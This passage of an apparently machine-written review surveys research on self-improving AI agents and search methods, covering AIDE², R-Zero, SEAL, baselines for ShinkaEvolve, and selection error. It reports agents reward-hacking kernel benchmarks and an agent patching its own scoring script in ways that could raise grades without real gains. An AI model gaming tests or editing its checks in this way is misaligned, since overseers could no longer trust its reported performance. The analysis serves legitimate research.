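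Srikanth and colleagues also measured objective hacking, which they call reward hacking. The agents wrote kernels, small programs that run on a graphics chip, and saw how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train real models. They counted a case as reward hacking if a kernel ran more than 2% faster by itself but crashed in training or kept less than half of that speedup. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% for the final agent. The human-engineered agent's rate was 39%.

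The fall is encouraging because the search never rewarded it. But the test had only 38 cases, so the final agent's lead over the human-engineered agent is three cases. The measure also counts kernels that really were faster in isolation but happened to work badly in training. Nobody has established which rewrites lowered the rate, though one of them added to every code-writing prompt a reminder that hidden data would determine the score.

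Another rewrite changed part of the evaluation. One task's scoring script failed on every test case if a single case failed, and the final agent includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues present the patch as repairing a flaw rather than exploiting it. The repair is reasonable, but it could also raise an agent's grade without making the agent better at research.

In the main run, the human-engineered agent made all the rewrites, so the improved agents never improved themselves. Srikanth and colleagues tested self-improvement separately, in what they call the ignition test. They put the best agent from the first 50 steps in the outer loop and compared it with the human-engineered agent in the same role. Each had three runs of 50 steps, all starting from the same inner agent. The average final grade was 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the human-engineered one.

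The improved agent's runs levelled off after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the other runs, which could mean that the improved agent improves agents faster. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because there were only three runs of each kind. AIDE² provides good evidence that its agents got better at research tasks, but not that they got better at improving agents.

### MetaSkill-Evolve: two loops at different speeds

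*MetaSkill-Evolve* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to skills, which are text files that tell an agent how to do a kind of task. A fast loop rewrites the task skill after studying a failure. A slower loop rewrites five other files that tell the fast loop how to diagnose a failure, which past attempts to consult, how many new versions to make, what edit to propose and how to apply it. The slow loop runs after every second round and bases its changes on how much the recent versions improved.

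The tests of the system covered questions about office documents (OfficeQA), questions that require web search (SealQA) and household tasks in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld). All versions of the system used the same model, Gemma-4 31B.

| Held-out accuracy | OfficeQA | SealQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 31.78% | 29.17% | 92.31% |
| Fixed hand-written skill | 36.09% | 29.41% | 90.38% |
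| Fast loop only | 48.94% | 37.21% | 92.31% |
| Both loops | 55.32% | 45.26% | 94.23% |

Adding the slow loop seems to bring gains of 6.38, 8.05 and 1.92 points. But the fast-only version also made just one new skill per round and couldn't use ideas from other branches, so the slow loop isn't the only difference between the two versions. The ALFWorld percentages are consistent with a test of 52 tasks, in which case the 1.92-point gain there is a single task.

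The OfficeQA result also varies a lot. In another experiment, the full system ran for six rounds instead of five, with three slow updates instead of two, and scored 48.94%, the same as the fast loop alone in the main test. So a small change in the setup, or chance, can move the score as much as the slow loop's apparent benefit. The two versions also soon had different skills to improve, so the comparison is not a swap test. Two slow updates are too few to show whether each update makes the next one more productive.

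### Is the improvement speeding up?

The September 2026 survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* concludes that some systems have, in limited settings, improved how they produce later updates, but that studies have not shown that improvement reliably accelerates. The November 2026 survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* warns that an agent can get stronger without the method used to improve it getting stronger.

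RSIFlow, which Chen and colleagues include in their audit, is one of the studies that come closest to testing acceleration. It ran the meta agents from rounds 0 to 4 on the same starting task agent. The evolved meta agents did better, but the study doesn't state that they had equal budgets.

Results from single runs are hard to interpret. AIDE² accepted rewrites at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, which shows no sign of acceleration, but the same agent made every rewrite, so there was little reason to expect any. In ECG-RSI, which improves a model that reads heart recordings, gains on outside benchmarks shrank from 13.07 points to 3.01 and then 0.38 over three rounds, but the improver might still have been getting better while the remaining errors became harder to fix.

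Research tends to require more resources as the easier discoveries run out. Srikanth and colleagues suggest that a system that improves its own ability to do research could counter this trend. Progress would speed up only if that ability grew faster than the remaining improvements became harder to find. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes two ways this could fail. Self-improvement might stall because good evaluation methods can't keep up, or the resources needed for each further round might grow rapidly.

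The ignition test shows how evaluation could become the bottleneck. Srikanth and colleagues found it too expensive to run enough repeats to tell which of two improvers was better. A system that had to choose its own next improver would face the same problem, and could replace a good improver with a worse one that scored higher by luck.

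## Can the search change a model's training?

A search can change a model's weights by supplying its training data. An evolved prompt or harness helps only while the model is using it, but training on what a search has found can improve the model itself. The usual process has four steps:

1. A model generates candidates, such as programs, answers or questions.
2. A test or a judge scores them, and the search drops the poor ones. It may also drop near-copies, or keep an archive with one candidate of each kind.
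3. The model trains on the rest, either by reinforcement learning or by fine-tuning, which makes it more likely to write texts like the ones the search kept.
4. The trained model generates the next candidates.

Lehman and colleagues did this in 2022, when they trained their mutation model on edits that the archive had accepted.

Variety matters because the model learns from its own output. Suppose 80% of the programs it writes use loops and 20% use recursion (functions that call themselves). Suppose also that 60% of the loop programs and 50% of the recursive ones pass their tests. If the model trains on every program that passes, loop programs make up 83% of its training data. If each new model writes programs in the same proportions as its training data, recursive programs fall to 4% after ten rounds, although they were only slightly less likely to pass. An archive with a cell for each style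 would keep recursive programs in the training data.

### Training on a varied archive

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*, tested whether a more varied archive makes better training data. They used a form of MAP-Elites to evolve prompt embeddings. A language model turns each token of its prompt into a list of numbers, and a prompt embedding is a set of such lists that needn't match any real words. Each one was eight tokens long and had about 32,000 numbers. The search changed these numbers but not the weights of the model, Llama-3-70B.

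The archive sorts programs into cells by meaning, length, complexity and style. To make a new program, the search picks a filled cell, alters its prompt embedding and has the model write a program from the result. It can change the embedding's numbers at random, blend them with another parent's, or push them in a direction that should lead to an emptier part of the archive. The search filled 41% of the cells, compared with 28% for *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, which had evolved stories with a model as judge. Recursive programs made up 23% of the filled cells, compared with 8% for the older method.

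Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned a smaller model, CodeLlama-7B, on 500 programs from each method's archive. It solved 68.2% of held-out programming problems after training on the new method's archive and 63.0% after training on the older method's. This suggests that variety helps, but both archives came from quality-diversity searches, so the test doesn't show how much either improves on ordinary sampling. The experiment also covered only one round of training, so it doesn't show whether an archive preserves a model's range over many rounds.

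### A model that sets its own questions

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model invents programming tasks and solves them, starting without any human-written tasks or solutions as examples.

1. The model sees a few of its past tasks and writes a different one, such as a short Python program with an input.
2. The computer runs the program. If it works, its output becomes the correct answer, and the task joins a growing store.
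3. The same model attempts the task several times. Depending on the type of task, it has to work out the output, the input or the program from the other two.
4. The computer checks the answers. A correct answer earns a reward of 1. The reward for inventing the task is 1 minus the share of attempts that succeeded, or 0 if all of them succeeded or all failed.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make the model better at both roles.

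The reward for inventing a task is 0.875 if one of eight attempts to solve it succeeds, and 0.5 if four succeed. The reward is therefore highest for the hardest tasks that the model can still sometimes solve.

Although every training task was about code, the average mathematics score rose by 10.9 points for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights and by 15.2 points for its coding version. Larger coding models improved more on mathematics and coding combined, with gains of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. Zhao and colleagues also report that a Llama model trained this way occasionally wrote alarming reasoning.

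Absolute Zero comes closer to open-ended search than the other self-training systems described here, because its store keeps growing and the supply of possible programs is unlimited. But the only push for variety is an instruction in the prompt. The reward doesn't depend on whether a task is new.

Researchers have since extended self-generated tasks to games and agents, according to *LongZero* (2026). Outside programming, however, there is often no way to run a task and get the right answer. *R-Zero* (2025) uses a vote instead. It trains two copies of a model, a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers each one several times. Training treats the solver's most common answer as correct. The challenger gets the highest reward when half of the solver's answers match the most common one, and loses reward if its question is worded like others in the batch. The solver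 then trains on the questions that produced moderate agreement.

Over three rounds, the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, rose by 6.49 points. But according to VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling*, as the questions got harder, the accuracy of their labels fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, judged against a stronger model.

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for ten rounds. It collapsed, and they traced the collapse to two faults in its questions.

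First, many questions had no proper answer, for instance because a condition was missing. The stronger model GPT-5.6-Sol judged 76.5% of a sample valid in round one and 39.5% in round five. Only 27.6% of the questions that passed R-Zero's filter in round five were valid. The filter probably makes the problem worse because the solver's answers disagree on flawed questions as well as hard ones, so flawed questions look hard. In a separate test, Li and colleagues repaired the 507 invalid questions in a set of 1,273. A model trained on the repaired set scored 49.91, while one trained on the original set scored 46.54.

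The second fault was repetition. By round five, three types of question made up 59.5% of a sample of 200. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares only wording, and it split the most common type into 22 groups, which made that type look rarer than it was. Novelty search failed in a similar way in the maze without outer walls.

Li and colleagues built a version called R-Quest to fix both faults. It first trains the solver to reject invalid questions and then penalises the challenger for writing them. It also compares each question with eight others from the batch and withholds the reward if any is the same type of exercise. A question passes this check about 43% of the time when 10% of the batch is of its type, and about 6% of the time when 30% is.

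| Qwen3-4B-Base | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score before training | 46.17 | 46.17 |
| Best score in rounds 1 to 5 | 49.10 | 51.64 |
| Score in round 10 | 34.60 | 51.92 |
| Accuracy of labels on valid questions, round 10 | 2.06% | 54.69% |

R-Quest avoided the collapse, but most of its gain came early, and the last five rounds raised its best score by only 0.28 points. It also collapsed when the validity check was removed. Removing the novelty check caused a milder decline, and the model still scored above the starting model. Comparing each question with 16 others reduced repetition further but lowered the mathematics score, perhaps because it blocked harder versions of familiar exercises.

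R-Quest also relies on an outside model at the start, GPT-5.6-Sol, which labelled the questions used to train the solver to spot flaws. Both R-Quest and R-Zero repeat a fixed training loop. They compare questions only within the current batch, so an old type of question can return in a later round.

### A model that writes its own study notes

SEAL, the system in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), teaches a model new facts by having it write its own training material, which they call a self-edit. For a passage of text, it works like this:

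1. The model reads the passage and writes a list of things that follow from it.
2. A copy of the model fine-tunes on the passage and the list.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. After the system has tried five self-edits for each of 50 passages, the model trains on the most successful ones, so that it writes better self-edits in the next round.

Before learning a passage, Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning on the passage alone raised this to only 33.5%. Adding the model's own notes raised it to 39.7%, or 47.0% after two rounds of SEAL's training in writing them. Notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%. When the model learned 200 passages together, SEAL's training helped less, raising the score from 41.0% to 43.8%.

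A second test used visual puzzles. Each self-edit specified how to make extra examples by rotating or flipping the given ones, and how to train on them. SEAL's self-edits led to the right answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before it learned to write them. But Zweiger and colleagues used only eight test puzzles with five self-edits each, so 72.5% is 29 successes out of 40. They also chose puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right training settings.

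A model trained with SEAL tends to forget earlier passages, and its scores on them gradually fell as it learned new ones. The method is also slow, because testing one self-edit means training a model, which took 30 to 45 seconds. It also needs ready-made questions for every passage, so it can't learn from text that comes without them.

SEAL is another fixed training loop, with no archive and no reward for variety. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) explains that a self-edit could in principle be any code that changes the system. SEAL limits self-edits to training data and settings, which a fixed procedure then applies.

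### Recombining failed attempts

A model learns little from reinforcement learning if it never succeeds. With GRPO, for example, if every attempt at a question fails, there is no better attempt to favour. This happened with 93% of the questions in MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require facts from several documents. Bidirectional Evolutionary Search (BES) is meant to build successful attempts out of unsuccessful ones (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*).

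The search keeps a pool of partial attempts at a question. It can extend an attempt, remove a step, move a useful step from one attempt to another, join the start of one to the end of another, or merge two. It also breaks the question into smaller goals and scores each attempt by how many it meets. For example, if the question is which of two authors was born first, one attempt may have found the first author's birth date and another the second's. The search is likely to pair these attempts because they meet different goals. The successful attempts then replace ordinary ones in GRPO's training.

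Xu and colleagues trained two Llama models on MuSiQue and also tested them on Bamboogle, a set of two-step questions from a different source. For comparison, they ran GRPO on attempts from Monte Carlo tree search, which extends promising attempts step by step but never combines them.

| Accuracy | Starting model | GRPO | GRPO with tree search | GRPO with BES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, 3 billion weights | 4.0% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 9.1% |
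| MuSiQue, 8 billion weights | 6.6% | 5.6% | 6.9% | 10.7% |
| Bamboogle, 3 billion weights | 24.0% | 16.8% | 18.4% | 30.4% |
| Bamboogle, 8 billion weights | 22.4% | 20.0% | 29.6% | 35.5% |

The models still got about nine in ten MuSiQue questions wrong, but BES was the only method in the table that improved their scores much. With the smaller model, each BES training step took 4.8 times as long as an ordinary GRPO step. Tree search took even longer and gained almost nothing, so extra computing alone doesn't explain the result. On a set of logic puzzles, removing recombination made BES worse, and removing the smaller goals left it no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Recombination therefore seems to help only when there is a way to identify which of its products are promising.

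BES is an evolutionary search that favours pairs of attempts with different strengths. Unlike quality-diversity search, it doesn't reserve places for different kinds of attempt. It also isn't open-ended, because each search is for the answer to one question.

### Evolving the workflow, then training on it

*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes MASS, a method that alternates between changing the harness and changing the weights. MASS is for research tasks, which have no answer key. It evolves workflows, which are written plans for dividing a task among several copies of a model. A workflow specifies each copy's role, its instructions, what it should report back, and the order in which the copies work.

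1. The model writes a workflow for a training task, and copies of the model carry it out.
2. The same model compares the result with the best so far and explains which is better. If the new workflow wins, it becomes the best. The explanation guides the next proposal.
3. After the search, the model runs the best workflow 18 times on each task, ranks the results, and fine-tunes on records of the better runs. The records leave out the workflow, so the model learns to divide up the work without instructions.
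4. The trained model starts the next cycle in all the same roles.

Step 2 is hill climbing, so MASS has no diverse archive. The variety in its training data comes from the eight tasks and from chance differences between runs.

Lee and colleagues ran two cycles on Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-weight model. Two stronger models then compared the trained model's work with the original's on three held-out research tasks. Excluding ties, they preferred the trained model's work 53.9% of the time after one cycle and 69.9% after two. On four public research benchmarks, the trained model's score per token of output was 1.2 to 1.6 times the original's. The scores themselves rose less evenly. The score rose from 1.58 to 2.40 on MLR-Bench, which tests open-ended machine-learning research, but only from 0.473 to 0.482 on DSBench's data science tasks, well within the variation between runs. On Terminal-Bench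 2.0, it fell from 37.3% to 35.2%.

The trained model learned to delegate. With no workflow in its prompt, it passed work to another copy of itself in 1 of 110 runs before training, 48 after one cycle and 87 after two. Its judgments agreed with those of the stronger models 73% of the time before training, 91% after one cycle and 93% after two, although it had trained only on records of doing tasks.

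There is some evidence that the model also became a better improver. In a comparison close to a swap test, the original model carried out its own workflows and those written by the model from the first cycle. Judges preferred the results of the newer workflows 64% of the time, but eight of the twelve tasks had supplied training data. Two cycles are also too few to show whether the gains would last, since R-Zero improved for three rounds before it collapsed.

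### Can agents design better training algorithms?

In all these systems, people design the training algorithm. A better algorithm could improve every later training run, including the one that produces the next agent. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li et al., 2026) measured how well agents can design training algorithms.

Agents worked on ten research projects, each with its own training algorithm or other method for producing a model. An agent had four hours on one GPU to improve the code, using a quick test to check its ideas. The finished code then ran from the beginning for up to 12 hours, and the resulting model was scored on a hidden test. The project's existing code ran under the same limits for comparison. Scores are on a common scale, where 0.1 means the agent's code matched the existing code and 1.0 is the best value the measure allows.

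The average score over 290 attempts was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging 0.250. In 124 attempts, the agent's code did worse than the existing code or produced no usable model. The improvements look small on this scale because a score of 1.0 is impossible on some tasks. For example, it might require predicting every word of a text with certainty.

Most agents adjusted the existing algorithm instead of redesigning it. Of 263 submissions with changes that Chi and colleagues could classify, 141 changed only settings such as the length of training or the learning rate. The other 122 changed how the model learns, for example by replacing the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Their average score was 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the first group. The better systems made such changes more often, so the changes may not account for the whole gap. As reasoning effort increased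 from the lowest setting to the highest, the share of agents that changed how the model learns rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

Some of the largest gains would be hard to reuse. On one task, a board puzzle, the agents with perfect scores replaced reinforcement learning with imitation of the best moves, which requires a program that can compute those moves. On another, the existing code removes weights from a trained model in a single pass. One agent added further training and cut the error measure from 53.4 to about 13. Both versions had the same time limit, but the existing code doesn't train at all, so part of this gain probably came from extra computation.

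In AI4AI-Bench, every attempt starts from the original code and no agent can build on another's ideas, so the benchmark doesn't test open-ended search. An archive might help, but scoring a single candidate can take 12 hours, so a search of even 80 candidates could take up to 40 days on one chip.

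## How much of the gain comes from the search?

A long search makes hundreds of calls to a strong model, tests many candidates and reports the best one. Almost any method that did this would improve on its starting point. To find out what the archive and the choice of parents add, a researcher has to run a simpler method with the same model, prompt and budget, then test the best candidate from each on tasks that neither method used.

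### Asking the same model again

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) made this comparison for systems that evolve programs in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. They focused on ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI. It resembles AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has found new algorithms and mathematical constructions but whose code isn't public. Both systems store earlier programs, show a language model a varied selection of high-scoring ones, and ask it for a better one. ShinkaEvolve also divides its programs into separate populations, mixes cheap and expensive models, and has tens of settings. Gideoni did part of the work as an intern at Sakana AI, and one of ShinkaEvolve's developers helped with the runs, so a careless setup is unlikely to explain the results.

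They wrote two baselines, each short enough to fit in one file:

- **Repeated sampling** sends the model the same prompt as often as the budget allows, runs every program and keeps the best.
- **Sampling with examples** starts with 20 programs. For each new program in the next round, it picks three that ran without errors, whatever their scores, and adds them and their results to the prompt. After ten rounds it starts again from nothing.

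The second baseline is a crude evolutionary search, since its programs build on earlier ones. But it takes parents only from the previous round and doesn't favor those with high scores.

The nine test problems came from the AlphaEvolve paper. The goal in each is to find a better bound on some mathematical quantity, such as the largest total radius of 26 circles that fit inside a square without overlapping. Each method had a budget of $20 for model calls per problem, compared with about $12 for ShinkaEvolve's published circle-packing run. All the methods used Gemini 2.5 models and the same plain prompt.

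Repeated sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on five. Sampling with examples won four, tied two and lost three. The ties were on problems where every method found the same bound. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so the small differences mean little. Seeing earlier programs seems to help, but at this budget there is no sign that choosing them cleverly helps more than choosing them at random.

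The baselines were also competitive in two other fields. AIDE, the comparison system in the second row below, was built for Kaggle's machine-learning competitions.

| Test | Budget | Rival | Repeated sampling matched or beat it on | Sampling with examples matched or beat it on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Kaggle competitions | 24 hours each | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
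| Programming contests (ALE-Bench) | 50 programs per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

In the Kaggle test, the first drafts of the code almost never ran, so both baselines needed an extra step in which the model read the error messages and fixed the code.

AlphaEvolve's published results were sometimes much harder to match. One problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, one more than the previous record, while both baselines reached only 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge to start from, so the gap doesn't show how much its search method contributed.

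### The prompt and the problem

Some of the apparent benefit of search comes from knowledge that a person put in the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert hints, such as that the circles should vary in size and that their placement at corners and edges matters. ShinkaEvolve found its best bound in all three runs with these hints, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. The hints made both baselines worse, lowering one's total from 2.632 to 2.626 and the other's from 2.636 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the developers wrote the hints to correct ShinkaEvolve's own typical mistakes. A comparison that gives each system its own prompt can therefore credit the search with gains that came from the prompt.

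The way a person states the problem can matter even more. One of the nine problems concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Each has a distance from zero beyond which it is never negative, and the task is to make the product of the two distances as small as possible. Mathematicians had reached 0.3523 with functions built from four standard curves, so a search only had to choose how much of each curve to use. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3521.

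Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to allow eight curves instead of four, and rescaled the curves to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all reached 0.3482. Searching within the old formulation had lowered the bound by 0.0002, and changing the formulation lowered it by a further 0.0039. Conversely, when they restricted the circle-packing problem by limiting every circle to a radius of 0.1, all three methods found the same, lower total of 2.514.

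None of these systems can change how its problem is formulated. If every program in an archive can only choose four numbers, no program can do better than the best choice of those numbers, however large the archive grows.

### Picking the luckiest agent

In another test, the methods designed agents for the AIME mathematics competition. Each agent could call a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, up to ten times per question. The searches selected agents using the 30 questions from 2024, which each agent answered three times. Gideoni and colleagues then tested the selected agents on the 2025 questions.

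The best method involved no search and simply asked the model the same question five or ten times, then took the most common answer. The agents designed by ShinkaEvolve, Meta Agent Search and repeated sampling all scored more than ten points lower on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones. The majority vote's accuracy fell by only about five points, so harder questions probably don't explain the agents' whole drop. When the researchers ran the selected agents ten times on each question, the agents' 2024 scores fell too, and ShinkaEvolve's agent was no better than the one from repeated sampling.

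This is selection error, which affects every search that picks a winner by a noisy score. Suppose a search produces 40 agents that each truly solve 60% of tasks, and it tests each of them on 60 tasks. The standard error of one agent's score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 60) ≈ 0.063

or about 6.3 points. The highest of 40 such scores lies, on average, about 2.16 standard errors above the true value:

0.60 + 2.16 × 0.063 ≈ 0.74

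The best agent will therefore appear to solve about 74% of tasks, an apparent gain of 14 points, even though no agent is better than any other. Luck can also hide a real improvement. If one of the 40 agents truly solved 66% of tasks, it would get the highest score only about one time in eight.

Retesting reduces the error. Suppose the search runs its eight best agents on 300 new tasks each. The standard error falls to 2.8 points, and the best of the eight will appear to solve about 64%. That is still too high, because the search has again picked the highest of several scores. A final test of that agent on new held-out tasks will give 60% on average, because those results played no part in selecting it.

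The two rounds of selection take 4,800 runs, while testing all 40 agents on 300 tasks would take 12,000. Gideoni and colleagues call this arrangement an evaluation cascade. When they added a cascade and a more robust way of comparing the agents' scores, repeated sampling found an agent about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

Running an agent several times on the same tasks corrects for luck in its answers, but doesn't show whether the agent just happens to suit those tasks. *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used three search methods to redesign agents for simulated robots that follow instructions to navigate buildings. One agent, found by an adapted version of Meta Agent Search, gained 4.0 points on the episodes used in the search, averaged over three passes. On held-out episodes, its success rate fell from 27.7% to 18.7%.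 When the researchers added its changes to the original agent one at a time, taking a vote over three model answers lowered success by 7.0 points. Voting had been the best method on AIME, so even a sound general technique needs testing on each new task.

Not every gain disappears in this way. All three methods also improved a second navigation agent, by 5.1, 6.6 and 5.6 points on held-out episodes. For two of the methods, most of the gain came from a single change that made the agent tolerate small errors in measured height.

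Suwandi, Yin and Murphy (2026), in *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery*, give a formula for how far selection can go wrong. If N finished candidates take m independent validation tests that played no part in the search, then with probability at least 1 − δ the expected score of the chosen candidate falls short of the best candidate's by at most

L · √(2 · ln(2N/δ) / m)

where L is the range of possible scores. The limit is loose. With ten candidates and 50 tests, it is about half the whole range. Its form is still informative, because N appears inside a logarithm and m does not. Going from 40 candidates to 400 raises the limit by about 15% (with δ = 0.05), while ten times as many tests cuts it by two-thirds. If the search has already used the tests to write its candidates, the formula no longer applies, since the candidates may fit those tests in particular.

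### What the testing costs

Better tests use more computing, and testing already uses the most computing in many of these systems. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, November 2026) measures how many tokens agents use to improve themselves when they have to keep working at the same time. This total, which includes tokens used on changes the agents reject, is the "tax" in the title, and RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.

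They gave agents a stream of tasks and scored each task before the agent could learn from it. One set of streams had 105 changes to software projects, and another had the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each method ran on both sets with two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. The six methods were:

- Static, an agent that never changes
- ReasoningBank, which stores lessons after each task and retrieves them later
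- EvoSkill, which writes skill files, tests them and keeps a small archive of the best versions
- Meta-Harness, which rewrites the agent's harness and tests each new version
- RRSI, which does the same but discourages edits that suit only particular tasks
- SRN, short for Simple Reflection with Notes, in which the model revises one short note after every four tasks if any recent task failed

SRN makes a single revision at a time and adopts it without testing. The note can't exceed 2,048 tokens.

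| Method | Average accuracy | Total tokens (billions) | Spent on improvement (billions) | Share of that spent on verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 54.5% | 0.93 | 0 | – |
| ReasoningBank | 53.6% | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0% |
| EvoSkill | 55.4% | 3.04 | 2.10 | 78.1% |
| Meta-Harness | 57.1% | 2.55 | 1.65 | 74.8% |
| RRSI | 54.9% | 2.73 | 1.77 | 93.6% |
| SRN | 59.2% | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0% |

SRN had the highest accuracy in three of the four combinations of model and tasks, and tied with EvoSkill in the fourth. EvoSkill, Meta-Harness and RRSI all spent more on improving themselves than on the tasks, mostly on running old and new versions to compare them. Some of this testing could not have changed anything. For example, Meta-Harness used 603,841 tokens to test a new version when its current version already had a perfect score on the test tasks, even though the rule accepted a new version only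 if it scored higher.

SRN's lead in accuracy is less certain than its lead in cost. Zhang and colleagues ran each combination only once, and on the command-line tasks with DeepSeek, SRN solved 70 and Meta-Harness 69. The setting also favors cheap methods. Each update could draw on only two to four recent tasks, so even a careful comparison of two versions was mostly noise. In the software streams, the agents also lost what they had learned after every 15 tasks, so a costly improvement had little time to produce enough benefit to justify its cost.

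On the command-line tasks with DeepSeek, the agent from Meta-Harness ran on about 0.34 million fewer tokens per task than SRN. But Meta-Harness used 578 million tokens to improve the agent, which would take about 1,700 tasks to recover, and the stream had only 89. A search this large can be worthwhile when its result will run many thousands of times.

### Searching without scores

Since testing costs so much and small tests give so little information, a search might do without scores. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, September 2026) tries this. An agent edits a copy of its own code after reading records of earlier editing sessions, which show what it tried, which tools failed and how it recovered. The edited copy then does the next round. The agent can check that its code runs, but it never sees a benchmark task or a score. Two lineages run in parallel for ten generations, and the agents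 in each read the other's records. One lineage has instructions to add missing abilities, and the other has instructions to get better at changing its approach when something fails.

Yang and colleagues tested only the two final agents, so they couldn't pick one that had scored well by chance. The two agents' average score beat the starting agent's in all six combinations of three benchmarks and two model families. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 with a GPT model, the starting agent solved 43.8% of tasks, and the final agents solved 55.1% and 44.9%. With a DeepSeek model, the starting agent solved 65.2%, and the final agents solved 73.0% and 71.9%.

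They also ran two searches that used scores. One always edited the newest agent, and the other chose parents from an archive.

| Method | GPT: SWE-bench Verified | GPT: SWE-bench Multilingual | DeepSeek: SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek: SWE-bench Multilingual | Search cost (GPT, DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 76.4% | 53.3% | 81.8% | 68.3% | – |
| Newest agent, with scores | 77.3% | 60.0% | 81.8% | 73.3% | $12.35, $8.59 |
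| Archive, with scores | 76.4% | 56.7% | 86.4% | 70.0% | $7.53, $7.90 |
| SelfSearch, abilities | 78.2% | 60.0% | 87.3% | 66.7% | $6.52, $4.03 for both |
| SelfSearch, approach | 75.5% | 58.3% | 87.3% | 73.3% | (same search) |

SelfSearch did about as well for less money, and the archive gave no consistent advantage. But the two scored searches had only ten tasks to guide them. For an agent that solves 80% of tasks, the standard error on ten tasks is almost 13 points, so those searches, too, had little reliable information about which agents were better.

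A likely reason for SelfSearch's success is that the model could identify the starting agent's faults without relying on scores. Yang and colleagues based that agent on the one from the Darwin Gödel Machine, which had a crude file editor. In its first two generations, the GPT version of SelfSearch added tools to replace an exact passage and to show selected lines. The Darwin Gödel Machine had found much the same improvements in a far more expensive search. An agent can discover that a file viewer is clumsy just by using it to edit its own code. Scores should matter more once the obvious faults are fixed and it is harder to predict whether a change will help or hurt.

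### Where removing the archive hurts

In other experiments, the more elaborate searches worked better. The Darwin Gödel Machine did better with its archive than when it always edited its best agent, and Hyperagents did better with an archive than without one.

Suwandi and colleagues ran a similar test in October 2026, with more repeats than most. In their system, Kernel Autoresearch, coding agents write kernels, which are functions that measure how alike two inputs are. Some prediction methods use a kernel to decide how far a result at one point applies to another. The system keeps its kernels in a MAP-Elites archive, shows some of them to the agent and discourages near-copies. Each version of the system ran 12 complete searches, and the researchers measured the resulting kernels' error on kinds of problem that the search had never used.

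| Version | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Full system with archive | 0.571 |
| Independent proposals | 0.617 |
| Archive, but only combinations of known kernels | 0.618 |

The full system beat independent proposals in 11 of 12 paired searches, which is unlikely to be luck. But the version without an archive also lacked feedback from earlier rounds and the check for near-copies. It kept only the best candidate from its last round, whereas repeated sampling keeps the best of all its candidates. The result therefore supports the combination of memory, feedback and variety, but can't show how much the archive contributed.

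The last row is consistent with what Gideoni and colleagues found about formulations. When the search had the archive but could not write new kinds of kernel, it did no better than independent proposals. The choice of model also mattered. In a separate set of searches, kernels from a mixture of three models had 3% less error than a standard kernel on average, and kernels from GPT-6 Astra had 8.3% less.

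Pirazzini and Lange (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares Using Language Models*. Least squares is the standard way of fitting a line or a more complex formula to data. They used ShinkaEvolve, which Lange helped to develop, to find faster programs for it, and on one task they also tried repeated sampling. ShinkaEvolve's program ran 1.71 times as fast as the starting program, and the best sampled program ran 1.48 times as fast. The score was fairly reliable here, because they timed each program several times alongside the starting program and used the median. The task also rewards accumulating improvements. In a program evolved for a similar task, the speed came from four separate changes, including a new stopping rule and a smaller summary of the data.

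### When does a broader search pay?

These results conflict less than they seem to, because an ablation removes one part of a system whose other parts depend on it, while a baseline replaces the whole system. An archive can therefore be essential to a complicated search even when a simple search performs at least as well.

The gain should also depend on the task. A broader search should help most on deceptive problems, provided the score is reliable enough to show progress. If a strong model can write a good answer in one attempt, more attempts may be enough.

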